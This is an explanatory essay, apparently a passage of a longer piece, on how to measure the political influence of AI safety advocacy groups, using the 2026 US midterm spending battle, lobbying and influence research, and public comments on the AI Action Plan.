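# Measuring the political influence of AI safety advocacy

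## What counts as AI safety advocacy, and what counts as influence

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments to act on severe or catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as AI-assisted biological attacks or an irreversible loss of human control over AI systems. At the start of 2022, the people who worried about these risks were mostly researchers and philanthropists, and they had almost no presence in party politics. By 2026, they were briefing legislators, backing state laws and spending tens of millions of dollars on election campaigns.

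The US congressional elections of November 2026 show how hard it is to tell whether AI safety advocates have gained influence. Two funding networks with opposite aims both claimed success. Public First wants stricter rules for AI developers, while Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that ten of the 17 congressional candidates whom Public First backed won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two races still uncalled.

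The two claims are compatible as statements about candidates, because the networks mostly backed different people and Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Backing safe candidates can make a win rate look better than it is. The cryptocurrency industry's committee Fairshake had advertised a success rate of roughly 92%, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A claim of influence means that some AI law will read differently because the network existed, and even a perfect record in close races would not establish that.

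### Advocates, funders and opponents

The advocacy groups differ widely in what they ask for. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research non-profit. Encode, which began as a youth organisation, works on particular bills in Congress and the states, as does Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group under the former congressman Brad Carson. The Future of Life Institute combines grants, open letters and lobbying. ControlAI, which started in the United Kingdom, presses lawmakers for binding limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley spent two decades on technical research before it began campaigning publicly for an international halt. PauseAI organises protests and volunteer lobbying for a pause. A law requiring developers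 to publish their safety plans would therefore be a solid result for Americans for Responsible Innovation but a very small one for MIRI.

For years much of the money came from a few wealthy donors, among them the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, through the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Electoral money came later. Carson, a Democrat, and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First and two super PACs, according to the Institute for Family Studies. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it discloses its donors, gives nothing directly to candidates and does not coordinate with them. The network also includes Public First Action, a type of non-profit that does not have to name its donors (cainhillier, 2026, *Capitol Hill Climbing*). The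 AI developer Anthropic disclosed that it gave Public First Action $20 million. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* described the gift as part of "the flagship AI safety political fundraising operation". A smaller committee, Guardrails Alliance, also spends against candidates whom the AI industry supports.

On the other side, Leading the Future's donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Trade groups such as Chamber of Progress argue against much of the proposed regulation, and the large technology companies also lobby on their own behalf. Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI's Future* puts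 the major AI companies' combined federal lobbying spending at $36 million for the first half of 2025, a total that does not separate AI from other issues.

### Where the movement ends

Anthropic is the hardest case to classify. It sells AI systems and competes with OpenAI, but also pays for campaigns to regulate their industry. The Israeli news site ynet, in *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), relaying an investigation by Politico, puts its gifts to organisations linked to Public First at about $40 million. Public First puts its own midterm spending at more than $63 million. The two numbers come from different counts, but if both are roughly right, Anthropic supplied about three-fifths of the money. The movement therefore looks much poorer if Anthropic is treated as an ally pursuing its own commercial interest rather than as part of the movement.

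Anthropic's spending could count as safety advocacy because it supports the same candidates and demands as money from donors with no product to sell, and a legislator who feels the pressure has little reason to care where it comes from. But an established developer may also gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive to meet. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, notes that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief AI adviser, continued after the elections to warn of regulatory capture by the top AI companies. His suspicion makes a law Anthropic wanted weak evidence of what the non-profits achieved, though it does not show that Anthropic's motive is commercial.

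AI safety advocacy is even harder to define because some of its allies have other concerns. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, urged Democratic members of Congress to disavow Leading the Future's endorsement, alongside 13 organisations concerned with children's safety, disability rights, technology oversight or AI safety, according to its *The AI Midterms, The OpenAI Serial Liar Problem*. Unions worry about jobs, and residents' groups about the electricity use and noise of data centres. Any of these groups may support the same bill as MIRI or Encode for reasons unrelated to human extinction.

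The advocates have widened their own message. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* quotes a press release in which Carson listed risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". Only the last is plainly about catastrophe. ynet attributes the regulation camp's success to this translation of an abstract fear into everyday grievances. After the elections, the Future of Life Institute declared victory for a "pro-human movement" (Kleinman, 2026, *Statement*), a label broad enough to cover nearly everyone with a complaint about AI.

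A workable narrow definition covers organisations whose main stated purpose is to reduce severe or catastrophic risks from advanced AI, together with the committees that they or their leaders run for that purpose. A broad definition adds every organised group that seeks public control over AI, whatever its reason. The choice changes the results:

- **Money.** In the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June 2026, Public First alone spent $15 million for Alex Bores, author of New York's AI safety law. Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all pro-safety AI committees. Against the $8 million that Leading the Future spent to defeat him, that is an advantage of a little under two to one or of nearly two and a half to one.
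- **Victories.** On election day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's report. Under the broad definition these are 40 successes. Under the narrow one they are local land-use decisions.
- **Attention.** ynet reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, and that 659 did so in the 2026 cycle. The broad movement therefore went from silence to saturation, while the same figures contain nothing about catastrophic risk.

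Totals depend on how a source defines spending as well as on which groups it includes. ynet puts midterm spending by all pro-regulation groups at $44.4 million, well below what Public First claims for itself alone. Since Public First is one of those groups, the two counts must define spending differently.

The narrow definition suits the question better because the disputed claim is about people who warn of catastrophe. However, it leaves out the allies without whom many bills would have failed.

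### Influence as a difference made

Political scientists have used "power" for several things. Dür and De Bièvre (2008), in *The Question of Interest Group Influence*, distinguish control over resources, control over actors and control over outcomes, and reserve "influence" for control over political outcomes. An outcome, in their usage, is either the official position that public authorities take or the policy as they carry it out. The definition is causal. The influence of a group on a decision is the difference between two states of the world:

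influence = (decision with the group) − (decision without the group)

Only the first term is observable. The second is the counterfactual outcome, and every method of measuring influence is a way of estimating it.

Success, as distinct from influence, is how close the decision comes to what the group wanted. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strict a law is, and legislators would settle on 5 if nobody lobbied them. Safety groups alone would move them to 7, and industry lobbyists alone would move them to 3. When both lobby, the law still comes out at 5. Without the safety groups it would have been 3, so their influence was two points. But if they had hoped for 9, they would probably call the result a defeat. Dür and De Bièvre warn that such counteractive lobbying, in which one side's effort offsets the other's, leads observers to underestimate a group's power.

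Public opinion creates the opposite error, making a group that asks for what voters already want seem more influential than it is. The evidence on voters' motives in the 2026 elections conflicts. Trahan (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, interprets the result as a vote for AI guardrails in her essay *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. ynet cites exit polls in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or central factor in their choice. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI decided votes only in certain local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation has become much more likely. The exit-poll figure is limited evidence that AI changed the result, because it combines AI with data centres and because voters who name an issue as central may have chosen the same party anyway. If Hashim is right,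 the election brought advocates much closer to success, but they did little to cause its result.

The definition of the movement also determines which groups are removed when estimating what would have happened without it. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate and would get 55 without any campaign. AI safety groups win over five more senators and child-safety groups another five, so the bill passes with 65. If one campaign were removed, the bill would still pass with 60 votes, but if both were removed, it would fail. The movement therefore made no difference to passage if it includes only the AI safety groups, but was decisive if it also includes the child-safety groups. If the bill had started with 52 votes, it would have passed with 62, and the loss of either campaign would have defeated it. Each campaign could then truthfully claim to have been decisive, so shares of influence need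 not add up to one.

### From resources to lasting policy

A series of stages links a group's effort to a government's decision. Each indicator belongs to one stage, and most of what observers can count falls between the first and the last.

| Stage | What it consists of | Indicators | Why the chain may break here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Money, staff, expertise | Grants, donations, pledges | Donors withdraw, or money goes unspent |
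| Activity | Lobbying, campaigning, protest | Lobbying filings, election spending | Opponents do as much or more |
| Access | The chance to put a case to decision-makers | Meetings, briefings, testimony, forums | Officials listen and do nothing |
| Attention | Officials treat the risk as a public matter | Catastrophic-risk language in statements | Talk commits nobody to a vote |
| Personnel | Sympathetic people hold office | Election results, appointments | Office-holders follow other priorities |
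| Decision | Laws, rules and budgets, or a refusal to act | Bill text, budgets, blocked proposals | The same decision might have come anyway |
| Lasting policy | Rules that remain in force, with money and staff | Survival of policies, later budgets | A new government repeals, overrides or starves them |

A group can help elect a candidate without controlling the candidate's later decisions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but Donalds then came out in favour of state AI regulation that the network's funders oppose, NDTV Profit reported. In Manhattan, Micah Lasher won without the backing of either network. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", according to Fortune.

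Groups that lose a political fight tend to take consolation in the attention it brought their issue. After Bores's defeat, Carson welcomed the prospect of another such fight because, he said, this one had made AI safety a salient issue. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress called this spin in an article posted on Encode AI's website. Both may have a point. A costly defeat can put a subject on the agenda, but a group's claim to influence can't be refuted if it counts victories as influence and defeats as publicity.

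Influence does not always pass through every stage. Dür and De Bièvre describe four routes to it: direct access to decision-makers, a say in choosing them, campaigns to shape public opinion, and structural power, meaning that governments adjust policy to keep investors from leaving. Companies that decide where to build and hire have structural power, while non-profits have no equivalent. Because this power can work without lobbying, comparing the two sides' meetings and spending may understate the industry's influence.

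Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. A federal law must pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out after the elections that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. When opponents use their influence to block a bill, their success produces no statute, so a count of enacted laws measures advocates' gains more accurately than their opponents'.

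### Two disputed setbacks and a timeline

The question of standing became more pressing after two events. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a large political donor and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many effective altruists prioritise AI risk. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. Two of the four directors who voted against him had ties to effective altruism, although the board's stated complaint was a lack of candour, not a dispute about safety.

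Observers disagree about the political cost. On one view the two affairs tied AI safety to fraud and to a botched coup, and gave opponents a label, "effective altruist", with which to discredit its advocates in Washington. On the other view the damage stayed largely within philanthropy and Silicon Valley, while legislators went on to take up the advocates' proposals. The main dates are these:

- **November 2022:** Republicans win the House of Representatives, while Democrats keep the Senate and hold the presidency. FTX files for bankruptcy on the 11th, and OpenAI releases ChatGPT on the 30th.
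- **March to May 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety a one-sentence statement on extinction risk.
- **30 October to 2 November 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI, and the United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- **17 November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Altman.
- **July to August 2024:** Labour takes power from the Conservatives in the United Kingdom, and the European Union's AI Act enters into force.
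- **September 2024:** California's governor vetoes the AI safety bill SB 1047.
- **November 2024:** Republicans win the presidency and the Senate and keep the House.
- **July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to strike a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- **August to November 2025:** Leading the Future and then Public First begin work.
- **September to December 2025:** California and New York enact laws on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable models.
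- **November 2026:** Democrats win both the House and the Senate, as Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported.

The dates rule out a simple before-and-after test. ChatGPT appeared 19 days after FTX's bankruptcy and drew more public attention to AI than any advocate had, so official interest could have risen during 2023 even if the scandal did serious damage. The OpenAI crisis came 18 days after Biden's order, when government interest was already high, and a later decline could be due to the change of president as easily as to the board's conduct. People who disagree about the damage may also have different stages of the chain in mind. FTX's failure immediately cut off grants, a loss of resources, whereas the claim about OpenAI concerns trust. A loss of trust would show up, if anywhere, in who still got meetings and whose drafts legislators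 still used.

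## Three ways political scientists measure influence

Judging how much FTX's collapse hurt the AI safety movement, or what its election spending achieved, requires an estimate of what governments would otherwise have done. Political scientists had already faced this problem when studying farm lobbies, oil companies and environmental groups. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, grouped their approaches into three methods. In process tracing, researchers reconstruct the steps between a group's action and a decision. To measure attributed influence, they ask participants or informed observers who mattered. To measure preference attainment, they compare the decision with what the group wanted.

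Three obstacles make influence hard to measure by any method. Groups work through several channels, from direct lobbying to structural power, and researchers can learn little about one channel from data on another. Counteractive lobbying, in which groups lobby to offset their opponents' efforts, can hide the effect of both sides. Groups can also exert influence at different stages, when officials set the agenda, make a decision or carry it out. Dür imagines a researcher who sees a European directive pass with hardly any lobbying and concludes that interest groups were ineffective. The groups may have shaped the text before the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published it, and so had no need to lobby later. A researcher could make the same mistake about an AI bill whose sponsor took its main provisions from an advocacy group before introducing it.

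### Process tracing

In process tracing, researchers first identify what a group wanted and what it did to get it. They then establish whether the group reached the decision-makers and how the decision-makers responded, compare the decision with the group's demands, and check whether the group said it was satisfied. They need documents, press reports and usually interviews to cover each step.

In a prominent example, Maria Green Cowles argued in 1995 that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of heads of large companies, helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty that committed governments to a single European market. As Dür recounts, her case relied on the Round Table's access to key decision-makers, on decisions that reflected its ideas, and on timing, since its campaign coincided with the revival of European integration in the mid-1980s. This evidence would also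 fit another explanation, in which governments already wanted a single market and welcomed business leaders who agreed with them. To separate the two explanations, researchers need more specific evidence, such as a draft that changed after a meeting, or an official who remembers what the government had planned before it.

Researchers who study only a few decisions can learn about nearly all the forces at work and weigh rival explanations, and in interviews they can challenge the answers. This method suits AI safety advocacy because there are too few AI safety laws for statistics on them to mean much. But it tends to underestimate influence. If lobbying took place in private, researchers may lack evidence for one of the steps between the lobbying and the decision, and a strict researcher may conclude that the lobbying had no effect. Interviews are an unreliable way to fill such gaps. Lobbyists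 like to claim impact, officials like to deny it, people remember unconnected events as a neat story, and researchers often talk to whoever is easiest to reach.

Two researchers can also agree on the facts and still disagree about how influential a group was, because process tracing has no standard scale for influence. An oil companies' forum opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution, and the fund was never created. The forum also succeeded in pushing decisions to the international level. The case study nevertheless concludes that the forum was not particularly influential, because it influenced only technical questions. Dür objects that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential. Technical questions are just as hard to separate from important ones in AI law. A computing-power threshold, for example, is a technical detail that can determine which developers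 a law covers.

How hard a group works is a poor guide to its influence. The European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform of agricultural policy, so the lobbies may get their way with little visible effort. Other groups campaign hard mainly to attract members or keep them happy. Generalising from case studies is also risky, because researchers tend to choose the most contentious decisions. Readers would learn little about uncontested AI provisions from detailed histories of California's SB 1047 and the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws.

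### Attributed influence

Researchers usually measure attributed influence with surveys. They list the relevant groups and ask each one to rate its own influence or that of the others, or they ask outside experts. Interviewing experts about industry capture of AI policy is a similar method. This approach is comparatively simple and covers every channel of influence at once. A respondent who rates a group's influence on farm policy is likely to consider lobbying, public campaigns, elections and economic pressure together.

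However, the answers record perceptions, and respondents have reasons to distort them. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents into organising. Its rivals may understate its influence, or exaggerate it to create a backlash. Dür reports that non-governmental organisations and business lobbyists in European trade policy each complained about their own weakness and the other side's power.

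The same incentives exist in AI policy. A safety group that depends on donors gains by claiming credit for a law, and an industry group gains by portraying the safety movement as a rich network that has captured officials. Both have reasons to call the movement powerful, so if they agree that it is, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Outside experts have less at stake, but they may repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful, or let one famous case affect a general rating. A survey of experts just after the 99–1 vote would probably have rated opponents of preemption (a federal override of state laws) higher than one a month earlier, whatever their influence on other issues. A score of four out of five also doesn't show what a group changed, such as which clause of which law would have been different without it.

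### Preference attainment

Researchers who use preference attainment start from the decision. They place each group's ideal policy, the existing policy and the final outcome on one scale, and compare the distances. Suppose that 0 stands for no rules specific to AI and 100 for a ban on developing advanced AI. Success and influence are then two different quantities:

success = |status quo − ideal| − |outcome − ideal|

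influence = |counterfactual outcome − ideal| − |outcome − ideal|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a distance counts, not its direction. Success is how much closer policy is to the group's ideal than it was before. Influence is how much closer it is than it would have been without the group. Two hypothetical cases, each with a safety group whose ideal is 80, show how much success and influence can differ.

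| | New-law case (hypothetical) | Rollback case (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Group's ideal | 80 | 80 |
| Status quo | 10 | 30 |
| Outcome | 40 | 20 |
| Counterfactual outcome | 35 | 5 |
| Success | 70 − 40 = 30 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Influence | 45 − 40 = 5 | 75 − 60 = 15 |

In the new-law case, a legislature tightens its rules by 30 points, from 10 to 40. But voters and other campaigns would have brought it to 35 anyway, so the group added only five points. In the rollback case, a new government relaxes the rules from 30 to 20, which looks like a defeat for the group. Without the group, however, industry lobbyists would have brought them down to 5, so it prevented a further loss of 15 points. Ranking the campaigns by success would put the new-law campaign far ahead, although the rollback campaign had three times the influence. Counteractive lobbying produces this kind of error, which matters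 for AI safety advocates in Washington, who have had to defend state laws against preemption since 2025.

Success is much easier to calculate than influence, because researchers can observe both the status quo and the outcome. To calculate influence, they must estimate the counterfactual, and small errors in that estimate can be larger than the influence being measured. If researchers can place the counterfactual in the new-law case only between 25 and 45, the group's influence could be anything from plus 15 to minus 5, so they could not tell whether the group had helped or harmed its cause.

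Some researchers use an official's opening position to estimate what the outcome would have been without interest groups' influence. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz studied 15 Commission proposals in four countries. They measured each group's influence by how much closer the final national position was to the group's ideal than the responsible ministry's initial position had been. This works only if the groups did not influence the initial position. On many of the issues, no group contested the ministry's first proposal. Dür suggests that ministries may have adjusted their positions in advance, or that voters may have chosen politicians who already agreed with the groups. If Public First helps elect a legislator who then writes a strict AI bill, a measurement that starts with the bill will not count that help as influence.

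Vannoni and Dür (2017) observe in *Studying Preference Attainment Using Spatial Models* that preference attainment has nevertheless become the dominant approach. It appeals to researchers because influence should show up in outcomes even if all the lobbying was secret, or if a government acted only because it feared losing investment. Researchers can also apply it to many decisions at once and generalise from them. Errors in single cases may then cancel out, but only if some overstate influence and others understate it. If most voters want stricter AI rules on issue after issue, public opinion will make safety groups look more influential than they are, and a larger sample will not remove this bias.

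A group's ideal also doesn't affect its success score when the status quo and the outcome both lie on the same side of that ideal. In the new-law case, a group that wants a total ban (100) and one that wants modest disclosure rules (45) both score 30, and so does a group at 80 that did nothing. Success scores can therefore show that policy moved towards what supporters of regulation wanted, but they can't be used to divide the credit among MIRI, Encode and the trade unions.

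Placing policies on the scale requires judgement. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial language models score California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, for its emphasis on safety and security. The scores ranged from 50 to 78.75. They measure emphasis rather than strictness, but a similar disagreement about strictness, of almost 29 points, would be nearly as large as the whole gain in the new-law case.

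A single scale also can't show that a group won on some parts of a law and lost on others. An AI law may, for example, require safety reports and protect whistleblowers but leave out liability for damage. Splitting the law into separate issues helps, but researchers must then find out what every group wanted on every issue, and groups may have stated bargaining positions rather than their real aims. Some issues also matter more to a group than others. Dür points out that a group that wins on only 20% of the issues may have won everything it cared about.

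### Why the starting point matters

The simplest studies of success ignore the status quo and measure only whose ideal is closest to the outcome. If the new-law example also included an industry group whose ideal is 20, the outcome of 40 would be 20 points from the industry group's ideal and 40 from the safety group's, so industry would appear to have won. But compared with the status quo of 10, the safety group would have gained 30 points and the industry group would have lost 10, because its distance from its ideal would have grown from 10 points to 20.

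Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall (2014), in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, used simulations and data on EU lobbying to compare spatial measures of lobbying success. Assessments depended on whether a measure included the reversion point, the policy that applies if negotiators reach no agreement. Exactly how the formula included it made little difference.

Researchers still have to choose which policy counts as the starting point, and their choices have differed. Vannoni and Dür note that Heike Klüver started from the proposal the Commission had before it consulted interest groups, while Patrick Bernhagen started from the British government's policy proposal. This choice could decide whether an AI safety group appears to have won or lost. Suppose the bill in the new-law case stood at 70 when its sponsor introduced it and at 40 when it passed. The safety group's success is plus 30 if measured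 from existing law but minus 30 if measured from the original bill.

Whether a group appears to have gained or lost also depends on the start date. If the rules in the rollback case had stood at 10 a few years earlier, before a friendlier government raised them to 30, the final position of 20 would be a gain of 10 over the longer period but a loss of 10 over the shorter one. The group's influence on the rollback is plus 15 either way. Federal AI policy has a similar history. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, so a study that starts in 2022, before the order existed, will probably show a better result for the advocates than one that starts in 2024.

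Even with a well-chosen starting point, this method does not account for delay. Vannoni and Dür illustrate it with the EU directive banning tobacco advertising, and caution that their calculation leaves out the seven years for which the Council, where national governments vote, blocked the directive. Those years were worth a great deal to tobacco companies. Likewise, an AI developer that delays a safety law for two years while it releases several generations of models may have achieved most of what it wanted, even if the law eventually passes unchanged.

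### Combining the methods

Dür recommends using several methods on the same decision, because he expects process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it. The EAR instrument, a systematic version of this approach, combines a group's view of its own influence, the views of other key players and the researcher's own reconstruction of events. He admits that this takes more work, which usually means fewer cases, and that researchers have no agreed rule for what to do when the methods conflict. The rollback case adds another difficulty, because there the success score understates the group's influence. A cautious process-tracing study could understate it too, and the group's actual influence would then be higher than both results.

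The paired comparisons method accounts for opponents more directly. For each pair of actors, researchers award a point to the one whose ideal outcome was closer to the actual one, or half a point each for a tie. They disregard matches that arose from other causes, such as an alliance with a stronger actor, and add up the points. An issue with 100 actors requires judging 4,950 pairs.

Paired comparisons also underrate actors with extreme aims, which is a serious problem for studying AI safety advocacy. Suppose a group campaigning for a total ban, at 100 on a policy scale, moves a law from 30 to 50, while a moderate group at 55 does nothing. The moderate group wins the comparison, even though the other group moved the law 20 points. Dür thinks this may explain an odd result for the 1992 climate convention, in which the United States scored well below Japan and the EU and barely above the oil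 exporters. The method would also underrate MIRI and PauseAI, whose strategy is partly to make milder rules look reasonable.

### What large studies of lobbying found

For *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) collected the positions of 1,043 non-state actors on 112 controversial issues from 70 legislative proposals that the European Commission made between 2008 and 2010. Business was less successful overall than citizen groups, whose causes have no direct link to their members' occupations. Two earlier studies, by Klüver and by Christine Mahoney, had concluded that the type of group made no difference.

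Dür and colleagues base their explanation on the starting point. Most Commission proposals regulate markets, most of them eventually become law, and a large majority of business actors often oppose them. Once a proposal exists, business can at best limit its losses, while citizen groups can expect to gain. Business defended itself better when there was little conflict over an issue and when the European Parliament had a restricted role, because a small circle of officials and lobbyists could then settle the matter.

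This finding is about success, and business could still have had considerable influence. Suppose companies want policy to stay at 10. If they would have faced a law at 60 without lobbying and end up with one at 40, their success is minus 30 but their influence is plus 20. The sample also leaves out any proposals that business lobbying stopped before the Commission made them, a weakness of such samples that Dür pointed out in 2008. The pattern also does not carry over easily to Washington, where most bills die and opponents of regulation usually need only to wait.

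The best-known evidence on Washington comes from Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They asked randomly chosen lobbyists which issue they had most recently spent time on. For each of the resulting 98 issues, they recorded who lobbied, with what resources and in which coalitions. Dür reports that in early results, a group's money only weakly predicted its success, and business was only slightly more successful than other actors. cainhillier writes in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work* that the team's 2009 book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, found no meaningful relationship between spending and success.

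These results make it unsafe to infer influence from the budgets of Public First and Leading the Future, but they do not prove that money is useless. Spending could matter a good deal and still correlate only weakly with winning, because heavy spending by both sides may cancel out and a side that fears defeat has the most reason to spend.

A group's goals may affect its success more than its spending does. According to cainhillier's summary of Mahoney's research, 81% of US advocates who defended the status quo reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those who sought change. Advocates fully attained their goals 60% of the time on niche issues, 33% on issues affecting a large sector and 7% on system-wide issues. On issues with no press coverage, 40% of advocates fully succeeded, and none did on issues with more than 50 stories, though that comparison covers only 65 cases.

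cainhillier expects these odds to favour the AI industry, which defends a light-touch status quo in Congress. That is true of safety legislation. On preemption the roles are reversed, because industry groups want a new federal law and safety groups want to keep the state laws that exist. Advocates who help to defeat a preemption bill therefore have the easier task, and a safety law that passed Congress would be considerably stronger evidence of their influence.

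### Public comments on AI policy

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It received 10,068 comments and published the plan on 23 July. Together, the comments and the plan provide nearly what preference attainment requires, which is a record of what groups wanted and what the government chose.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of the comments closely and used a language model to sort the whole collection by type of organisation and worldview. One of the six worldviews, "Safety Advocate", prioritises long-term and catastrophic risks. In a trial, two models' labels matched for about 99% of organisation types but only about 85% of worldviews. Safety advocacy was largely absent among technology companies, with Anthropic the notable exception.

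The categories fit the AI safety movement poorly. Carvão and colleagues also count Intel as a safety advocate, mainly for its proposals on hardware security and privacy, which have little to do with catastrophe. Their civil-society category contains 9,318 of the 9,583 comments they kept, from individuals, universities and trade associations as well as from PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. Their paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan, so they could not compare the groups' preferences with the outcome.

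After the plan came out, the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *AI in every home* compared it with the 755 comments from organisations. The plan matched common requests for AI education, for data centres and energy supply, and for cooperation between government and industry. It left out three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It addressed risk only slightly, through measures such as investing in understanding how AI systems work so that people can control them better, and supporting evaluations of their performance and reliability.

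On this evidence, organisations that wanted binding federal rules had little success, while those that wanted research and testing had some. That success does not show that they influenced the plan. The plan cites earlier executive orders on AI education and the workforce, and Biden's order also dealt with training, so the education proposals could have been included without the comments. Anthropic asked for federal evaluations of national-security risks and tighter export controls, and the plan endorsed evaluations and stronger enforcement of export controls. But IAPP also found that the plan went further on export controls than the comments generally did, which suggests that the administration had its own reasons. Only earlier drafts, or the recollections of the officials who wrote the plan, could show whether any submission changed it.

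In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations by ten agencies. For comments of equal length, civil-society organisations cited 2.3 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities 2.4 times as many. This counts against the suspicion that companies use public comments to bury regulators in technical evidence, though companies may still have the advantage in private meetings. Tran and colleagues could not test who influenced the outcomes, because many of the consultations have not led to any regulation.

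Their data also do not separate AI safety groups from other civil-society organisations. They excluded comments shorter than two pages and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, so their figures would leave out almost all of a letter-writing drive by PauseAI volunteers. Earlier research suggests that this omits little influence, since mass comments have had almost no measurable effect on final rules.

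An agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence that the comment had influence. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues report his finding that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide. A safety group whose comment is cited in a final rule therefore still has to show that the comment changed a provision.

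The EU's AI Act would be a natural test for preference attainment. Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith (2024) examined what non-state actors wanted from AI regulation in the EU. Tran and colleagues cite this research as an example of preference coding, which supplies the groups' ideal points. To score success, researchers would also need positions for the final Act and for the law that would have applied if negotiations had failed. Since the alternative to the Act was no general AI law, almost any version would give supporters of regulation a positive score and opponents a negative one. Researchers would learn little from those scores about AI safety groups, which were mainly interested in the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. They would need a separate scale for those rules and evidence of who caused the changes between drafts.

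## Meetings, briefings and lobbying records

To show that a group changed a law, researchers usually have to show first that the group reached the people who wrote it. They can look for evidence of this contact in lobbying registers and lists of officials' meetings, but legislators created these records mainly to expose paid lobbying, and the records omit much of what AI safety groups do.

### What the registers record

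In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a lobbyist as someone who is paid for the work, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20% of their time for that client or employer on lobbying over three months. An organisation that employs lobbyists must register once it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying (the threshold since 2025). Registrants then file a quarterly report, the LD-2, which lists their lobbyists, their total lobbying income or spending, the issues they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

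The lobbying disclosure form leaves out most of what a study of influence would need. Hillier's *Feeling the Elephant* examines a late-2024 report on Microsoft's $60,000 payment to the lobbying firm West Front Strategies. The report lists three lobbyists, one of whom had worked for the Republican Senate leader Mitch McConnell for eight years. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went on AI or which offices the lobbyists visited. Searching reports by keyword is also unreliable. A search for "safety" finds work on protecting children online as well as on AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and before mid-2025 nearly all the reports that mentioned preemption were about financial institutions.

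Tax law lets charities lobby within limits, and they must register at the same thresholds as everyone else. Many stay below those thresholds because their staff spend most of their time on research. The Act does not count testimony at a hearing, a written answer to an official's question or a published report as a lobbying contact, and it does not cover appeals to the public to write to Congress. Foundation-funded fellows in congressional offices do not appear in lobbying records either, because they advise the office and do not lobby it for a client.

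Other jurisdictions publish different things, and Canada's register is the most useful for tracing contacts with individual legislators.

| Record | What it shows | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| EU Transparency Register | Organisations' goals, addresses and finances | Which legislators and laws they target |
| EU published meetings | Meetings of commissioners, senior officials and members of the European Parliament | Informal contacts |
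| UK ministers' meeting lists | Date, organisation and a few words on the purpose | Backbench MPs, peers outside government, most civil servants |
| UK Register of Consultant Lobbyists | Clients of hired lobbyists who contact ministers or the most senior officials | Organisations' own staff |
| Canada's Registry of Lobbyists | Dated reports of arranged conversations with office-holders, including MPs and senators | Organisations below the registration threshold |

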